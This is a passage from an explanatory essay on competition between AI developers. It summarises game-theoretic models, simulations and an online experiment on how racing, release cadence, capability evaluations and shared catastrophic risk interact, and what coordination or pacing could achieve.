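| Usual underestimate of danger | 0.5 levels | 2 levels |
| Average delay in detecting the crossing | 0.5 periods | 1.5 periods |
| Chance of missing it by level 10 | Almost none | Just under 10% |
| The same chance if k falls to 0.1 above level 6 | About 10% | About 40% |

The last row represents a company that has few tests for the most dangerous abilities. Its record looks good until its models reach those abilities. If the threshold lies in this poorly tested region, the chance of missing the crossing rises above 80%.

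Bova and colleagues expect competition to lead to this. As the rewards for launching early increase, developers spend less time and money on new tests. The old tests still work for a while, so the estimates of danger look accurate and may even improve. Once models pass the levels the tests cover, the estimates quickly fall behind. OpenAI's experience partly fits this pattern. Its models kept outgrowing its cyber tests in 2025 and 2026, but the company replaced those tests with harder ones.

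Uncertainty can cause the same failure even without competition. If danger has risen slowly in the past, testers may prepare for another slow rise and have nothing ready when it speeds up. Testers who put all their effort into one distant threshold can also miss the trend leading up to it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests for dangers near the current level and tests for more severe ones.

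Their study gives some support to scaling up in small steps. If companies make only a few large jumps, testers have fewer chances to learn how danger grows with capability, and an estimate can suddenly become badly wrong. In one of their scenarios, where models are approaching a threshold and tests have underestimated them before, they suggest that governments consider requiring developers to do this.

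But their formula also implies that small steps alone don't make a crossing easier to detect. The chance of missing a crossing depends on how far the model is past the threshold and how good the tests are, not on how many releases it took to get there. With the same tests, ten steps of 0.1 give the same chance as one step of 1. The advantage of ten steps is that testers can use the time between them to write better tests.

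These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured k for real tests. Bova and colleagues also assumed that competitive pressure reduces investment in tests, and then worked out the consequences. Their study explains how racing could hide a threshold crossing, but not how often this happens.

### Half as long to study each model

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) emphasizes the time between steps. The paper is mainly about countries competing to build AGI, but one of its arguments applies equally to companies. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each model for safety work before developers replace it. They will therefore have learned less when the next level of capability arrives, and at every level after that.

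They combine this with a simple picture of safety from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. Safety research raises the safety range, and general AI research raises the frontier. The developer is safe as long as the safety range stays ahead of the frontier. If the frontier is about to overtake it, the developer has to hold back, and tests that reveal the danger are of little use if the developer can't hold back.

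This is a strong argument against faster progress, but not against small steps themselves. If a company makes a year's progress in twelve monthly releases instead of two half-yearly ones, researchers still have the whole year to study it. Each model is the newest for less time, but researchers can study stages of development that the company would otherwise have kept private. The argument applies when frequent releases come with a faster overall pace. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so that case is realistic.

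Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider the best reply, that safety research needs capable models. Researchers learn more by studying systems closer to the ones that worry them, and AI can do some of the research itself. If AI doubled both the pace of development and the output of safety researchers, the researchers would need only half as much time.

Some safety work can't speed up that much, however, including laws, international agreements and experiments with people. The results of the largest laboratory trial on AI and biology came out 272 days after the release of Claude Opus 4. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow about 5.6-fold in 272 days, whether companies release a new model every month or twice a year. Small steps make it easier to apply a finding from one version to the next, but a finding that comes out nine months after a model's release will still be out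 of date.

### When small steps help

A developer can learn safely from a mistake that it can still correct. If customers use a model through OpenAI's or Anthropic's own systems, the company can restrict the model, add a filter or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can apply what it learns only to its next model. Small steps also give little protection against a single failure that causes irreversible harm, such as the theft of a dangerous model.

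A developer also has to learn from each model before it releases the next. If a company needs 90 days to discover a new kind of misuse and build a safeguard against it, but releases a model every 56 days, it will release at least one newer model with the same weakness before the safeguard is ready. A developer that takes iterative deployment seriously would set its release interval by how long it needs to learn from each model, which doesn't depend on when a rival launches.

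Someone must also be willing to stop a release that looks like a minor update. OpenAI did so when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Otago Daily Times reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Frequent releases probably made that decision easier, because customers could keep using a model less than a month old. A company that released one large model a year would have lost far more by cancelling it.

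## What formal models and experiments say about racing

Researchers can add or remove a rival in a mathematical model and calculate how each company's best decision changes. They can also pay people to play a simplified race. These methods are useful because nobody can observe when OpenAI would have launched GPT-5.2 if Google had not been in the market. Models and experiments can identify conditions that make racing dangerous, but they can't measure how much any real company has raced.

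### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is larger, winning depends more on capability and less on skipping precautions.

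A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers losing as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, and that μ = 2 and e = 1. The result depends on what they know:

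- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Both choose s = μ/(en) = 1. The stronger team wins by 0.6 to 0.2, with no risk of disaster.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Each chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), which is c/2 here. The stronger team chooses 0.8 and wins by 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% risk.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** The stronger team sets its safety at its lead divided by e, or 0.4. This gives it a score of 1.2, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions at all. The risk is 60%.

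The same team wins every time. It gives up safety only to protect its lead, and the more it knows about the threat, the more it gives up in this example. Averaging over all possible capabilities, with e still at 1, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
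| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

More teams usually mean more risk. A team that expects to win only one time in five rarely faces the consequences of its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful. The exception is the middle row at μ = 10. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and they are less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

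### Two companies that can change speed

In that model, each team chooses its safety level once and can't respond to what the others do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability, A, grows at that speed. A safety threshold, X, rises at a fixed rate g, strictly between 0 and 1. X is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, so it resembles Carlsmith's safety range more than the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks.

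No disaster can happen while the more advanced firm is at or below X. Above X, one can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Its probability per unit of time, called the hazard, can rise with the distance above X. Until a disaster happens, firm i earns exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), where j is its rival. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at the smaller rate β. Both firms discount future profits at rate r.

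Firms can race, which means moving at speed 1, or pace, which means moving at speed g to stay level with the safety threshold. To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh calculate an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would harm the firms as much as the changing hazard they face if they race.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria when firms start level at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
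| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The first cutoff is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms earn more by racing, even after allowing for the hazard, so they would race even if they trusted each other completely. The public might still want them to slow down, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits when they weigh a disaster.

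The second cutoff is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. When the effective hazard is between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down while the other races. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 0.400 to each firm and racing together is worth 0.345. A firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down until its rival, which keeps racing, catches up.

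The threat of a future race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other does and races forever if the other breaks away. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. A firm therefore does better by continuing to pace (0.400) than by breaking away (0.345).

Faster safety research also helps. If the hazard stays at 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 0.2 and 0.4, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. This gives some theoretical support to Amodei's proposal for pacing. In the middle range, however, the model can't predict which equilibrium companies will choose.

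### What companies need to know about each other

A company's threat to race deters a rival only if the company notices when the rival starts racing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between building a model internally and deploying it, because rivals first see the model at deployment. A company that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can respond.

With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers above, pacing is possible only if the lag L is at most about 0.6, where 1 is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. If the hazard is above the second cutoff, pacing is possible with any lag. Employees described unreleased models to Mills, so a long lag is realistic. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag.

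In an earlier model, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Fast detection limits how far they go. But if a firm suspects that its rival will never stop, somewhat faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still.

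Fudenberg and Koh's result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different kinds of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are, and knowing that a rival is close behind can give a team reason to take fewer precautions. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model learn whether their rivals have slowed down, and restraint is easier when they know that a rival has.

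Evaluators might therefore do the most good by confirming a company's pace without revealing how capable its models are. That may be hard in practice. Rivals could learn from METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace both that Anthropic had sped up and that they themselves might be falling behind.

### The commercial prize and the shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between racing and coordination. In the model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

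The labs go too fast for two reasons. Arriving early gives a lab a better chance of winning a commercial prize. And because a catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, each lab bears only part of the harm it risks causing.

Gan compares how much danger a month of delay must remove before labs will accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, the amount is r, the monthly discount rate. For a racing lab it is

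Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. In the baseline, r is 0.25%, N is 3, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. Racing labs therefore require 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times as much as under the common rule. At this value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

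The prize accounts for most of that difference, but its share of the extra risk depends on the order of Gan's calculation. Removing the prize first eliminates 91% of the gap in the chance of catastrophe, but the prize explains only 39% of the gap if Gan first makes each lab bear the full consequences of the danger it adds.

| Computing power every lab spends on safety | Chance of catastrophe if labs race | Chance under a common rule on pace |
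|---|---|---|
| 5% (baseline) | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

When every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, which cancels part of the requirement's benefit and leaves nothing for customers. A real company would find it harder to stop serving customers, but the labs in Gan's model care only about the final prize and surviving to the end.

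These percentages are outputs of a fitted model, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, and chose κ to match, so the model isn't evidence of whether real labs race that hard. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the benefit falls from 69 percentage points to 21.

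The low figures under a common rule also depend on how useful extra time is. Gan assumes that safety research during a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. With that much to gain, the labs cut capability research to 0.06% of their computing power and take 69 months instead of 18, which is almost a pause. If the rule can delay them by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47%. If safety knowledge didn't grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

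A lab that slows down alone reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. But the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so in the model the labs race as before. The audits could still help by increasing safety work, though the 53.6% in the table suggests that more safety work alone would leave most of the danger.

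Publishing every capability finding immediately would slow the labs as much as a rule that applied to all of them, because no lab could get ahead. Real open-source releases come later and are less complete, and foreign rivals can also use them, which Gan leaves out.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online and used 338 of them, from 172 pairs, in their main analysis. The two people in each pair played rival companies and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

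A Safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5. An Unsafe choice also earned more points. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players could expect about nine rounds. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

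Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would beat a rival who always chose Safe, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer choices at 90% than at 60%, but found almost no difference (a Cohen's d of 0.03, or 3% of the typical spread between people). The 10% group, which they added later, differed from the others by about a third of that spread. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

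The findings about rivalry come from analyses that the researchers had not planned. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, with a 95% range of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more aggressive throughout. For players whose own last choice was Safe, it found an odds ratio of about 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

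The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the most detailed analysis, after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. By contrast, players who had chosen Unsafe were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

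This experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, although OpenAI's "code red" looks like the behaviour of a company that has fallen behind. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition made them take more risks than they would have taken alone. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to everyone.

### More than two rivals

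Fudenberg and Koh's main models and this experiment have only two players, but Segreto counted seven developers of flagship models. This limitation is common. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another two-player model, acknowledges that private companies and smaller countries may also be in the race.

In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. These figures assume that each new lab brings its own computing power but that the total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each new lab also adds danger, each lab may do less capability research, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated.

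In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) instead model a fixed amount of resources split among firms, and find that firms shift resources from safety to speed as their number grows. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers could then reduce the risk in some circumstances, but would also concentrate power in fewer companies.

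Visible restraint can still work with more than two firms. If all but one have stopped, the last one has no reason to continue beyond a certain level of danger. The second-to-last firm to stop can count on this, and so can the one before it. But this works only if every firm can see what all the others are doing, so a single secretive developer could make it fail. Anthropic's promises to delay have the same weakness.

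*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models in the same kind of race, in groups of up to five. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs, so these results are poor evidence about how companies would behave.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and temporary leads

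People who think racing is unavoidable often see it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that view but illustrate it with simple payoffs. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

Adding a shared danger can change this. If any race has a 30% chance of wiping out both sides' payoffs, racing alone is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, less than the 3 from holding back together. Racing together is worth 1.4, still better than the 0 from holding back alone. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, so holding back depends on trusting the other side to do the same. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also disputes the prisoner's dilemma framing, and lets readers enter their own estimates of the danger.

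Company leaders' statements fit the second version better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. However, neither man's answer committed him to a pause.

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Gan, one competitor also wins a decisive prize, but real AI models seldom lead for long. A company that expects another chance within weeks has less reason to take a large risk with any single launch. Repeated releases also let companies respond to one another, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where profits are ongoing and no competitor has to win.

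Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race needs a clear finishing point, which is why countries don't race for GDP. They think AI has one only if it could let the winner dominate everyone else, and in 2025 they doubted that a race to AGI was under way. Their argument is a fair objection to treating every product launch as part of a race, but it is less convincing for AI that speeds up AI research, because a company could use a temporary lead to build a lasting one.

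### When competition rewards safety

Most race models leave out the ordinary cost of selling a faulty product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

Suppose a company could earn an extra $10 million by skipping a test, but doing so creates a 5% chance of a public failure that would lose it $500 million in business. The expected loss is $25 million, so the company runs the test. Competition can strengthen this incentive, since unhappy customers can switch to a rival. Google's delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro was probably a response to this kind of pressure.

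But customers can punish a company only for failures that they notice and can trace to it. They will notice if a model deletes their files, but they may never learn that it helped a stranger plan an attack, and the victims may not be customers. A large enough catastrophe might also leave no customers to punish the company. Competition can therefore make AI products more reliable while doing little about the dangers that capability thresholds are meant to catch.
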